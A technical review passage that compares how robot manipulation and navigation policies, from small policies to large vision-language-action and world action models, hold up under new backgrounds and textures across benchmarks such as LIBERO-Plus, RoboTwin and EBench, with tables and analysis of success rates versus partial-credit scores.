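In the navigation study *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (November 2026), Srivastava, Sathish and Rao tested this with success rates and many more policies. They trained eight types of policy to find a bed, fridge or television in five simulated houses, with five seeds per house and no variation in a house's appearance during training. They then changed one aspect of a house's appearance at a time, and checked in the simulator that the reachable floor and the starting positions stayed the same.

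New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings cut the mean success rate from 0.94 to 0.66. No other single change brought it below 0.86. New lighting left it at 0.92, and added clutter had no effect.

| Policy | Original surfaces | New surfaces | Success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no world model), from scratch | 0.94 | 0.59 | 63% |
| PPO with random colour changes in training | 0.93 | 0.59 | 63% |
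| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.53 | 60% |
| PPO, frozen masked autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.47 | 51% |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 78% |
| DreamerV3, from scratch | 0.91 | 0.71 | 78% |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.75 | 76% |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 90% |

Frozen DINOv2 helped both with and without a world model. The other two frozen encoders did worse than learning from scratch, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two versions of TD-MPC2 also differ in image resolution and in how many frames they receive at once, so a difference between their results could have more than one cause.

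The effect varied greatly between houses. New surfaces lowered mean success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another, where even TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 fell from 1.00 to 0.70. Each house had only one repaint, so the difference could come from the new materials or from the house itself. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that a policy may use a floor or wall to recognise where it is, much as the arm may have used the wood grain. If so, some of the loss would come from removing a useful landmark.

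Jones and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why DINOv2 helped in their study but not in the one by Schneider and colleagues, though they tested none of them. The earlier study varied appearance during training, used simulated scenes that looked less like ordinary interiors, and passed the frozen features through a single linear layer. The tabletop results support the first reason. The third seems weakest, because Schneider and colleagues found almost no difference when they replaced the linear layer with a deeper network, and Jones and colleagues saw a large benefit with a simple projection.

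Frozen features reduce but don't eliminate the performance loss from a new background, even in systems that have no trained policy and search for actions directly with the world model. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested three such planners on pushing a T-shaped block into place. The two built on frozen DINO features performed far better under visual changes than the one trained end to end, but a new background colour was difficult for all three. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also tested one of these planners, DINO-WM, and its performance fell by 10% to 40%, depending on the new background.

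### What a 28% drop in return leaves open

Jones and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often their best policy still delivered the object on the darker table. A hypothetical reward shows how widely that rate could vary. Suppose each of 200 steps earns 1 point if the object is at the goal, 0.7 if the gripper is holding it elsewhere, and 0 otherwise, and that random movement earns nothing. On the original table, the policy grasps the object after 20 steps and delivers it 20 steps later, so its return is 174. Three very different outcomes on a new table would all appear as a 28% drop in return.

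| On the new table | Mean return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy takes 69 steps to grasp the object, then delivers it 20 steps later | 125 | 100% |
| 72% of episodes go as before and the rest earn nothing | 125 | 72% |
| The policy grasps the object after 20 steps but never delivers it | 126 | 0% |

Each case would need a different remedy. A slow policy may be good enough already, one that fails in some episodes may need more varied objects or positions in training, and one that never delivers has a problem with the last stage. The drop of 106% is much less ambiguous. If a delivery earns far more than random movement, a policy that averages below random must have made few deliveries, if any.

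## Large robot models under changed textures in LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin

The encoders in the earlier experiments were pretrained on photographs or video, and a policy was then trained on one set of scenes. Large robot models usually go through more stages of training. A vision-language model is trained on web images and text, often trained further on robot demonstrations from many laboratories, and then fine-tuned on a benchmark's tasks. With a new tabletop or wall, some of these models succeed almost as often as before, while others succeed less than half as often.

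### How LIBERO-Plus changes LIBERO

LIBERO has 40 evaluation tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and by 2025 many models succeeded in over 95% of rollouts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested how much of that success would survive if they changed one aspect of a task at a time. They used seven kinds of change:

- **Background textures:** new materials for the room, from a collection of 950, or a random texture on the table or floor.
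- **Lighting:** a different colour, direction, highlight strength or shadow setting.
- **Camera viewpoint:** an external camera up to twice as far away, moved around the scene by as much as 75°, or turned by 2° to 10°.
- **Robot start:** different initial joint angles.
- **Object layout:** added objects, or a target in a new position.
- **Instruction:** a longer or less direct wording.
- **Sensor noise:** blur or fog in the image.

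Only the first is a background shift.

Fei and colleagues generated 500 variants for each suite and each kind of change, 14,000 in total. They ran several models on these, removed variants that all or most models solved, and balanced the rest across subtypes, leaving 10,030 in the final benchmark. The largest share removed was from background textures, which went from 2,000 variants to 1,076, while 1,599 camera viewpoint variants remained.

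### Ten models on new textures

The figures below are success rates, with the last two columns covering changes to the camera and to the robot's starting state. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions in chunks, and RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT.

| Model | Original | New textures | Drop (points) | Success retained | New camera view | New robot start |
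|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 92.5% | 2.8 | 97% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 | 95% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 90.4% | 7.1 | 93% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6% | 83.6% | 14.0 | 86% | 57.9% | 30.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 15.2 | 84% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 15.7 | 83% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
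| π0-fast | 85.5% | 67.7% | 17.8 | 79% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 50.5% | 37.4 | 57% | 4.0% | 41.1% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% | 51.2 | 33% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 14.5% | 64.6 | 18% | 0.3% | 30.2% |

These models lost an average of 23 points with new textures, the smallest drop for any of the seven changes. They lost 62 points with a new camera view and 60 with a new starting state for the robot. With new textures, Nora, OpenVLA and WorldVLA lost between 37 and 65 points, while the other seven models lost 11 on average.

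Those three models rely on a single external camera, which Fei and colleagues blame for their weakness under new lighting. It can't explain their weakness under new textures, because the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera also uses only the external view and had the smallest texture drop of all. Removing the wrist camera did increase OpenVLA-OFT's drop under new lighting, from 11.3 points to 27.1.

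Pretraining on robot data does not separate the two groups either. OpenVLA was trained on more than 970,000 robot trajectories before fine-tuning, and OpenVLA-OFT starts from its weights. The two models differ in how they produce actions and how they were fine-tuned. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA all output movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words, while the four models in the OpenVLA-OFT family output continuous values. But π0-fast also uses tokens and lost only 17.8 points, so the output format is at most part of the explanation.

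The ranking of the seven changes also depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each one, and there is no common scale for comparing the size of a change to a brick wall with that of a 60° camera movement. A benchmark with smaller camera movements could make textures look like the harder test.

### The fall from 95% to below 30%

In the 2025 abstract of *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues link a performance drop "from 95% to below 30%" to changes in camera viewpoint and the robot's starting state. The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives the same numbers without linking them to particular changes, so a reader could think they apply to any perturbation, including a new wall.

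The results for individual models rule that out. Three models that succeeded in about 95% of rollouts before any change fell below 30% under at least one change. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera fell that low under new camera views, π0 under new camera views and new robot starting states, and UniVLA under new camera views and sensor noise (25.3%). With new textures, this version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.5% of rollouts, π0 in 78.5% and UniVLA in 80.0%. Only OpenVLA and WorldVLA fell below 30% with new textures, and both were below 80% before any change.

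### When the camera moves too

A policy can handle a new background in an otherwise familiar scene and still depend on the old one. The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* reports how OpenVLA-OFT performed under two changes, separately and together, with 2,000 trials per condition. Its success rate was 85.75% with new textures alone, which is lower than in the main comparison. It was 57.30% with a new camera view alone and 37.70% with both changes.

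If the two changes acted independently, the combined success rate would be close to the product of the separate rates, 0.8575 × 0.5730, or 49%. The actual rate is 11 points lower. Taking 97.1% as the original rate, new textures removed about 12% of successes under the familiar camera and 34% under the new one. Textures and sensor noise together also lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would predict, to 51% instead of 61%. For textures and lighting, the combined rate was close to the prediction, with no significant interaction.

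Task length may also matter. On the final benchmark with new textures, OpenVLA succeeded in 50.4% of the Spatial tasks but only 19.4% of the Long ones, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.3% of the Spatial tasks and 86.8% of the Long ones. Errors have more time to compound in long tasks, although these tasks may also be harder with the original textures. In a small real-robot test of picking up cookies, new backgrounds lowered performance by 40 points, as much as new camera views did.

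### The 2026 models and PICA-WAM

By late 2026, the best models had almost no room left to improve on the background tasks. In October, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PICA-WAM*, reached an average of 93.3% on LIBERO-Plus, the highest in their comparison, and 99.3% on background textures. Their base model, InternW0-Δ, already averaged 92.8% and scored 99.4% on textures. The 0.1-point drop on textures amounts to one or two more failed rollouts across 1,076 variants. The overall gain came mainly from instructions, noise and lighting, while the score for camera views fell from 90.6% to 86.7%.

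The method is easier to judge on a weaker model. PICA-WAM is a way to train world action models, which start from a pretrained video generator and predict both future video and the robot's actions. Zou and colleagues argue that these models have a built-in reason to be sensitive to backgrounds. To predict the next frames, a model has to represent the wallpaper, and the part that produces actions reads the same features. Showing it altered images during training helps, but ordinary training never compares an altered image with its original. PICA-WAM adds that comparison:

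1. It alters the appearance of a training clip, for example its colours, brightness or sharpness, and sometimes crops or rotates it slightly. The recorded actions remain correct.
2. The model in training, called the student, processes the altered clip and learns to predict its video and actions as usual.
3. A second copy, called the teacher, processes the original clip. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.
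4. A small extra network maps the student's action features from layer 8, and training pulls them towards the teacher's action features from layer 20.

Let h₈(x′) be the student's features for the altered clip, h₂₀(x) the teacher's for the original, and g the extra network. The total loss is

L = L_video + L_action − 0.05 × cos(g(h₈(x′)), h₂₀(x)),

where the cosine, averaged over the action features, is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The teacher and the extra network are unnecessary after training, so the finished policy runs no slower.

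Zou and colleagues tested each ingredient on Fast-WAM, a world action model with no pretraining on robot data.

| Training | New textures | Average of five visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips only | 60.6% | 69.6% |
| Original clips, with teacher | 60.6% | 71.6% |
| Altered clips | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Altered clips, teacher sees the same appearance | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| Altered clips, teacher sees the original (PICA-WAM) | 79.3% | 83.1% |

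Most of the improvement on textures came from the altered clips. None of the alterations replaces a wall or a tabletop, so what the model learned from changes in colour and sharpness carried over to new materials. Adding a teacher brought another five or six points, but whether the teacher saw the original clip made no real difference. PICA-WAM's new idea, comparing original and altered appearance, did help on average across the five visual changes.

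Zou and colleagues also measured how far a visual change moves the model's internal features. They paired images of the same simulated moment with and without the change, and divided the distance between the two images' features by the distance between the features of two different moments in the episode. At a ratio of 1, the change in appearance moves the features as far as real progress in the task does. For types of change absent from training, which include backgrounds, lighting and camera views, the ratio in the video features was 0.76 with ordinary training, 0.66 with altered clips and 0.46 with PICA-WAM. After 32 steps, the visual change had displaced the gripper by 16.4 mm with ordinary training, which would be enough to miss many grasps, compared with 11.2 mm with altered clips and 6.2 mm with PICA-WAM.

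PICA-WAM also raised the success rate of a third model on the EBench benchmark, from 55.3% to 61.4%.

Other scores on the background tasks suggest that the type of pretraining matters. Neither StarVLA nor Fast-WAM had robot pretraining. StarVLA, which is built on a vision-language model, scored 95.7%, while the published version of Fast-WAM, which is built on a video generator, scored 53.7%. This fits the argument that predicting video keeps a model dependent on appearance, although the two models differ in many other ways.

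Small differences between these scores deserve some caution. Removing variants that most models solved should have lowered success rates, and for camera views it did for all ten original models. But on background textures, all ten scored higher on the final set than in the first comparison. OpenVLA, for example, rose from 25.3% to 34.8%. Balancing the subtypes may have left a larger share of easy textures.

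### A white background that was no easier

RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-arm tasks, can test a harder kind of background shift. In its clean-to-random version, models are fine-tuned only on demonstrations with a plain white background, default lighting, a fixed table height and no stray objects. These conditions, including the background, vary only in the test. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026) gives success rates for each change separately and for all of them together.

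| Model | Pretrained on robot data | White background | Random backgrounds | Success retained | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | No | 58.1% | 27.1% | 47% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-RobotManip from scratch | No | 71.6% | 60.6% | 85% | 22.6% |
| Abot-M0 | Yes | 70.7% | 56.5% | 80% | 36.0% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 67.0% | 92% | 47.9% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Yes | 43.6% | 40.4% | 93% | 20.7% |
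| Qwen-RobotManip | Yes | 73.2% | 74.6% | 102% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-RobotManip with episode history | Yes | 84.7% | 82.4% | 97% | 69.4% |

The model trained "from scratch" had no robot pretraining, but it still started from a pretrained vision-language model. In this table, the two robot-pretrained versions of Qwen-RobotManip output joint angles.

The standard Qwen-RobotManip did slightly better with random backgrounds than with the white one it had just trained on. The Qwen Team suggests that the model's pretraining data contain so many real scenes that random backgrounds were more familiar than plain white. The from-scratch version, which had no robot pretraining, did 11 points worse with random backgrounds, which supports part of this explanation.

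The claim that white was the less familiar background has weaker support. Zou and colleagues describe the benchmark as using 100 rollouts per task. Each rate would then come from 5,000 rollouts, and chance alone would produce a difference of 1.4 points or more about one time in nine. A version of the model that outputs gripper movements instead of joint angles also improved, from 74.0% to 75.8%. But the stronger version, which uses the episode's history, lost 2.3 points with joint angles and 2.6 with gripper movements. If white backgrounds were generally harder after this pretraining, that version should have improved too.

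Qwen-RobotManip's pretraining data also has less variety of scenes than you would expect from its roughly 38,100 hours. Of those, 24,808 hours come from replacing the human hands in 1,933 hours of first-person video with up to 15 different pairs of robot arms, so the same kitchens and workbenches recur with different arms. Even so, the original video and over 11,000 hours of robot recordings include far more backgrounds than the fine-tuning data, which has one.

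Whatever caused the 1.4 points, a test condition is "shifted" only relative to particular training data. Random textures are out-of-distribution relative to the white fine-tuning scenes, but they may be well within the range of the robot pretraining data or the web images used before that. RoboTwin's label refers only to fine-tuning, the one stage that every model in the comparison shares. The same test can therefore be a hard shift for StarVLA but resemble data that Qwen-RobotManip saw in earlier training.

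Retention has a related problem, because it relies on the assumption that a policy performs best in the original scene. A value of 102% means that this assumption failed.

StarVLA's results also show that robustness on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of robustness on another. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 95.7% with new textures, close to its 98.0% on ordinary LIBERO, but on RoboTwin it lost more than half of its successes. The Qwen Team concludes from LIBERO-Plus that pretrained vision-language models are already robust to new backgrounds, but StarVLA's losses on RoboTwin and the from-scratch model's 11-point drop limit that conclusion. Training with RoboTwin's single white background may let a policy depend on the background more than training with LIBERO's scenes does. RoboTwin's tasks are also harder for StarVLA, so a small error in its actions may be more likely to cause failure.

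### A small policy and a large one in Colosseum V2

None of these comparisons includes a small policy without pretraining. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares one with a large model on 28 simulated one-arm and two-arm tasks. The small policy, ACT, uses an image network of about 11 million weights and learned only from the benchmark's demonstrations. The large model, π0.5, has an image encoder of about 400 million weights. Both trained on 100 demonstrations per task without visual changes, and each ran 200 test episodes for every combination of task and change. The benchmark changes background colour, background texture, table colour and table texture separately.

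Across all the visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by an average of 28.57% on one-armed tasks and 29.06% on two-armed tasks, while π0.5's fell by 7.73% and 9.86%. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5's success rate fell less because its encoder is larger and was pretrained on web data. These averages also include changes to object colours, lighting, stray objects and camera position, so they describe visual robustness in general.

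ACT was the better policy in the original scenes, with average success rates of 29.2% on one-armed tasks and 44.5% on two-armed tasks, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Because the starting rates differ, it matters whether the reported drops are percentage points or shares of the original rate, and the paper's wording allows either. If they are shares, π0.5 kept over 90% of its successes and was clearly more robust. If they are points, π0.5 had less room to fall, and its drop of 9.86 points could be most of its 12.6% success rate on two-armed tasks. The overall rates can't show which reading is correct, because the averages in the main chart leave out tasks with an original success rate below 10%.

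### Removing the background altogether

If fine-tuning damages pretrained features, as Jones and colleagues found for DreamerV3, protecting those features should make a large model less dependent on the background. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA and π0 in SimplerEnv in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025). They masked the background pixels in scenes that otherwise resembled the training data, and ran 300 episodes of each of four tasks in the unmasked scenes.

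The method has three parts. The model has two image encoders, one frozen and one trainable. It outputs each movement as a string of digits, which reuses what the language model learned about numbers. It also continues to train on questions about images alongside the robot data. In the table, the "full method" has all three parts, and the second row leaves out the frozen encoder. The last column is a separate test that varies backgrounds, table textures, lighting, stray objects and camera position.

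| Model | Original background | Masked background | Mixed visual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| OpenVLA, digits and image questions only | 78.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| OpenVLA, full method | 78.5% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| π0 | 62.6% | 57.3% | 53.2% |
| π0, full method | 69.2% | 61.2% | 59.9% |

As Grover and colleagues emphasise, their models had the highest success rates with the background masked. But the effect of masking is the difference between the first two columns, where the results are less clear. Standard OpenVLA improved by 20 points when the background was masked, and its success rate at picking up a can rose from 36.7% to 76.3%. It did depend on the background, but the original background lowered its success rate. For π0, the full method raised success both with and without masking, but it also increased the loss from masking from 5.3 points to 8.0.

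The frozen encoder is the part most directly meant to preserve visual features. Adding it to the other two parts raised OpenVLA's success by only 0.2 points with the background masked and by 3.5 points under the mixed visual changes. Used alone, it raised OpenVLA's success in the original scenes from 35.0% to 55.6%, so its small effect with the background masked may be partly because the other two parts already provide some of the same benefit.

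Masking is also an unusual background shift. It should make a task easier by removing distracting detail, but harder by producing images unlike anything in the training data. A change near zero could mean that the background doesn't affect the policy or that the two effects cancel out.

### Ignoring backgrounds or having seen them

The latest models may score high because they have learned to ignore walls and tabletops, which don't matter to the task, or because their training covered so many surfaces that few in the test are effectively new to them.

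Fast-WAM offers some of the best evidence that learning to disregard one kind of visual change can help with another. It improved by 13.6 points on new textures after training on clips with changes in colour and sharpness, although none of the clips had a replacement wall or table. Its gripper also strayed less from its path when the appearance changed.

OpenVLA-OFT fits this explanation poorly. A policy that ignored backgrounds would lose about the same share of its successes to new textures wherever the camera stood, but OpenVLA-OFT lost almost three times as large a share after the camera moved. Other tests by Fei and colleagues suggest a different reason for some of the robustness in LIBERO-Plus. Success dropped sharply when they moved the target objects, and when they named a different target in the instruction, models usually reached for the original one. A policy that has memorised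 where to reach relies less on the image, so a new wall affects it less. Such a policy still uses the image, since replacing every camera view with black frames brought success close to zero.

Several results favour the second explanation. Robot pretraining removed the 11-point loss on RoboTwin, and StarVLA, which had no robot pretraining, did much worse there. Fei and colleagues tested broader training directly by fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 trajectories with varied scenes, using textures that did not appear in the test and camera angles 5° away from the test angles. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 91.0% to 93.9% with new textures, where there was little room to improve.

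The two explanations overlap because a policy can learn to ignore surfaces by training on many of them, as in the earlier example of the 81 tabletops. They lead to different predictions for a surface unlike any in training, such as a mirror or a moving screen. To test those predictions, researchers would need to know which surfaces a model had seen at every stage of training. Zou and colleagues know which alterations they applied, but the video generator inside Fast-WAM had already learned from footage of many rooms.

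## EBench, where success and progress are reported together

Unlike RoboTwin's clean-to-random test, *EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also varies the backgrounds during fine-tuning, and it tests policies with textures and lighting left out of the training scenes. It reports both a success rate, p, and a progress score, S, for four VLAs. Readers can therefore solve S = p + (1 − p)q for q, the mean score of the failed rollouts, and work out how much of a disagreement between the two measures is arithmetic.

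### Twenty-six tasks and four kinds of shift

The simulated robot has two arms on a moving base. In ten tasks it carries an object from one place to another, such as a remote control to its holder. Nine are long sequences, such as loading a dishwasher or making a sandwich. The other seven take place at a table and need finer movements, such as fitting a peg into a hole. One policy has to perform all 26 tasks. Each of the four VLAs started from its published weights and was fine-tuned with the same recipe, using 6,600 demonstrations totaling 91.4 hours.

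The 510 test episodes fall into four groups:

- **Background:** new scene textures and new lighting, with familiar objects and instructions.
- **Object:** a differently shaped object of the same category.
- **Instruction:** a new wording of the same command.
- **Mix:** all three changes at once.

Each group has 130 episodes except Object, which has 120. The background group is the closest to a pure background shift, but it changes the lighting as well as the surfaces, and no result separates their effects.

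The training scenes already vary in texture, objects and wording, and Gao and colleagues divided each of these into separate pools for training and testing. The policy is therefore tested on walls it hasn't seen, after training on scenes where the walls already varied. As with the 82nd tabletop, training has already given the policy a reason to ignore texture, so EBench can't measure how a policy copes with its first change of background.

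For comparison, each policy also ran 130 episodes, five per task, in scenes from the training pool. The simulator's renderer is not fully repeatable, so Gao and colleagues evaluated each policy three times and reported the average and the spread.

### How EBench awards partial credit

Each task is an ordered list of stages, and each stage has conditions the simulator can check, such as a cup resting on a tray or a door reaching a certain angle. The score rises when the robot meets the conditions of the next stage, and a rollout succeeds only when the robot meets those of the last stage. Every successful rollout therefore gets the full score, as the formula requires.

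The *Benchmark Overview* on EBench's website describes a different rule, under which an episode earns full marks if the robot meets the goal and zero otherwise. The average score would then equal the success rate, but the two differ by more than ten points for most systems on the public leaderboard, so the leaderboard scores must include partial credit.

In the per-task results in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), each system's score equals its success rate on seven tasks, including putting an apple in a bowl and putting a bookmark on a book. These tasks give no partial credit, so a failure always scores zero.

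### Success on new backgrounds

With new backgrounds or reworded instructions, the four VLAs succeeded in 29% to 42% of rollouts. The range was 21% to 41% with new objects and 19% to 38% with all three changes. π0.5 had the highest success rate in every group. Gao and colleagues report only success rates for these results, but Yao and colleagues list both success rates and task scores for eight fine-tuned policies on the leaderboard. The table shows six of them, with scores out of 100. Like InternW0-Δ, OpenWAM-α is a world action model pretrained on robot data.

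| Policy | New backgrounds: success | Score | New objects: success | Score | All three changes: success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-α | 61.5% | 76.7 | 52.5% | 65.7 | 44.6% | 60.4 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 55.4% | 72.2 | 40.8% | 56.5 | 33.8% | 48.5 |
| InternW0-Δ | 51.5% | 67.2 | 49.2% | 64.5 | 44.6% | 61.9 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 57.5 | 41.7% | 53.4 | 34.6% | 45.7 |
| π0 | 42.3% | 54.7 | 28.3% | 42.2 | 24.6% | 39.4 |
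| Fast-WAM | 32.3% | 44.0 | 21.7% | 29.5 | 21.5% | 33.0 |

All six policies did better with new backgrounds than with new objects, on both success and progress. This is unsurprising, since a new object can require a different grasp.

The leaderboard has no results for training scenes, but in the EBench paper π0 succeeded in 41.3% of rollouts in those scenes and π0.5 in 44.9%. With new backgrounds, π0's success rate was therefore no lower, and π0.5's was less than three points lower. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate evaluations. With reworded instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 46.2% of rollouts on the leaderboard, but no model exceeded 42% in the EBench paper. Success rates based on 130 rollouts can evidently differ by a few points between evaluations.

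### What happens to q

Gao and colleagues calculate retention over the whole test set, so these figures cover all four kinds of shift. The last three columns below are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Success, training → test | Success retained | Score, training → test | Score retained | Score retained if q stayed the same | q, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVLA | 28.3% → 24.7% | 87% | 42.1 → 37.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.19 → 0.17 |
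| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1% → 27.6% | 83% | 44.2 → 40.2 | 91% | 90% | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| π0 | 41.3% → 34.4% | 83% | 57.1 → 50.9 | 89% | 91% | 0.27 → 0.25 |
| π0.5 | 44.9% → 41.0% | 91% | 58.7 → 56.8 | 97% | 95% | 0.25 → 0.27 |

Every model kept a larger share of its score than of its success rate. In the test scenes, π0.5 kept 97% of its training-scene score and 91% of its training-scene success rate. Its q rose from (0.587 − 0.449) / (1 − 0.449) = 0.25 in the training scenes to (0.568 − 0.410) / (1 − 0.410) = 0.27 in the test scenes. If q had stayed at 0.25, π0.5 would still have kept 95% of its score. About two thirds of the gap between 91% and 97% would therefore have appeared without any change in q, and the rest comes from the rise in q.

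The two measures also rank the models differently. XVLA retained more of its success rate than InternVLA-A1 (87% against 83%), but InternVLA-A1 retained more of its score (91% against 89%). InternVLA-A1's failed rollouts got about as far in the test as in training, so, as usual, partial credit kept its score from falling as sharply as its success rate. XVLA's failed rollouts got slightly less far in the test, so its score fell almost as sharply as its success rate.

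A separate set of 154 episodes with unseen objects most clearly shows how arithmetic alone can make the score fall less than the success rate. InternVLA-A1's success rate fell from 33.1% to 20.8%, a 37% drop, while its score fell from 44.2 to 33.8, a 24% drop. With q fixed at its training value, the formula predicts a score of 33.9. Failed rollouts earned no more partial credit on average than before, but there were more of them contributing to the score.

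Changes in q as small as 0.02 are hard to interpret. π0.5's success rate in the training scenes had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across the three evaluations, which is more than its drop of 3.9 points in the test. Its retention of 91% could easily have been near 100% or well below 90%.

A change in which tasks fail can also change q. Suppose half of a policy's failures come from tasks without partial credit and score 0, and the other half score 0.5, so q is 0.25. If a shift then causes extra failures only on the tasks with partial credit, q rises even though the robot gets no further on any task. A rise from 0.25 to 0.27 is too small to rule this out. Comparing q task by task would avoid the problem, but five training-scene episodes per task produce too few failures to average.

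### Reversals as small as one rollout

Gao and colleagues also trained four models on EBench from random weights. Ranked by success or by score, two pairs change places.

| Model, trained from scratch | Success | Score | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| XVLA | 15.7% | 27.7 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 15.9% | 25.0 | 0.11 |
| π0 | 24.8% | 39.2 | 0.19 |
| Fast-WAM | 25.0% | 36.6 | 0.15 |

In both pairs the success rates differ by 0.2 points, or one rollout in 510, which is too small a gap to show that one model finishes more tasks while the other makes more progress. At most, the reversals show that two models with nearly equal success rates differ in how far they get when they fail.

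Even the score differences, 2.7 and 2.6 points, may be due to chance. Yao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty for two other systems that ran the same 510 episodes. Those systems' scores differed by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 7.1, so a difference smaller than about three points would not have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The EBench paper also gives two values for the pretrained XVLA's test score, 37.5 in one table and 38.7 in another. None of these models was trained a second time, and another run might have changed the order again.

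Larger reversals occur on single tasks. In a task with a microwave, π0.5 succeeded in 6 of 15 rollouts and scored 50, while InternW0-Δ succeeded in only one and scored 64. Someone choosing a policy for that task would pick π0.5 by success rate but InternW0-Δ by score. When results are averaged over all tasks, the leaderboard rankings by success rate and by score are nearly the same, as they were in RoboChallenge.

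Pretraining made a much larger difference than any of these. It raised π0.5's success rate from 15.9% to 41.0%, its score from 25.0 to 56.8, and its q from 0.11 to 0.27. Pretrained π0.5 finished more tasks and also got further in those it didn't finish. XVLA and π0 gained nine to ten percentage points in success rate and 11 to 12 points in score. All these figures come from the test set. Without results in the training scenes for the models trained from scratch, it is unclear whether pretraining made the policies more robust or just better at the tasks.

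### PICA-WAM's uneven gains

Zou and colleagues' method, PICA-WAM, matches a model's features for altered and original clips. When they applied it to OpenWAM-α, the model's overall success rate on EBench rose from 55.3% to 61.4%, and its score rose from 70.0 to 74.9. Mobile and tabletop tasks contributed differently to these gains.

| Tasks | Success | Gain | Score | Gain | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
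| 19 mobile tasks | 60.2% → 67.5% | 7.3 | 74.1 → 78.3 | 4.2 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| 7 tabletop tasks | 42.1% → 45.0% | 2.9 | 59.6 → 66.3 | 6.7 | 0.30 → 0.39 |

On the mobile tasks, the smaller gain in score is close to what the formula predicts. Turning a failure into a success adds only the credit that the failed attempt had not already earned. With q at 0.35, a 7.3-point gain in success rate should raise the score by about 4.8 points, and the actual gain was 4.2.

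On the tabletop tasks, the same calculation predicts a score gain of 2.0 points, but the actual gain was 6.7. Most of it must have come from rollouts that still failed but got further. The success rate alone would not have shown this improvement, since it rose by only 2.9 points, or four more successes in 140 rollouts. The change so far makes little difference to a user who needs the peg in the hole, but a researcher could conclude that the policy now gets stuck later in the task.

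Zou and colleagues don't break down these results by type of shift, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tests with changed backgrounds. They also took OpenWAM-α's original results from the leaderboard and did not train a version on altered clips alone. In their LIBERO-Plus experiments, altered clips accounted for most of the gain on new textures, and the same could be true here.

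### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on EBench. It is a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts text and images, and it controlled the robot directly without any robot-specific training. The model receives views from three cameras and the measured positions of the arms, grippers and base. It replies with one to six target positions, the simulator carries them out, and the model gets new images only when the movement is finished. A typical command lasts 48 simulation steps, while π0.5 chooses new actions every 30 steps and InternW0-Δ every 10. For each task, the model also has an annotated description of one demonstration, with selected images.

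GPT-6 Astra trailed InternW0-Δ by 2.5 percentage points in success rate (46.7% to 49.2%) but by only 0.6 points in task score (65.4 to 66.0). Of GPT-6 Astra's 273 failed rollouts, 188 earned some credit. Its failed rollouts averaged 0.35, compared with 0.22 for π0.5 on the leaderboard.

On the peg task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20% of rollouts, and every failed rollout earned half credit for bringing the peg to the right place. Its score was therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. If a new background had stopped it from ever inserting the peg, but it had still brought the peg to the right place every time, its success rate would have dropped to zero and its score only to 0.50.

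| Test episodes | GPT-6 Astra: success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 50.8% | 69.2 |
| New objects | 44.2% | 64.8 |
| Reworded instructions | 44.6% | 62.0 |
| All three changes | 46.2% | 64.3 |

On new backgrounds, InternW0-Δ had one more success than GPT-6 Astra in 130 rollouts, but GPT-6 Astra's score was two points higher. This is another reversal that depends on a near-tie in success.

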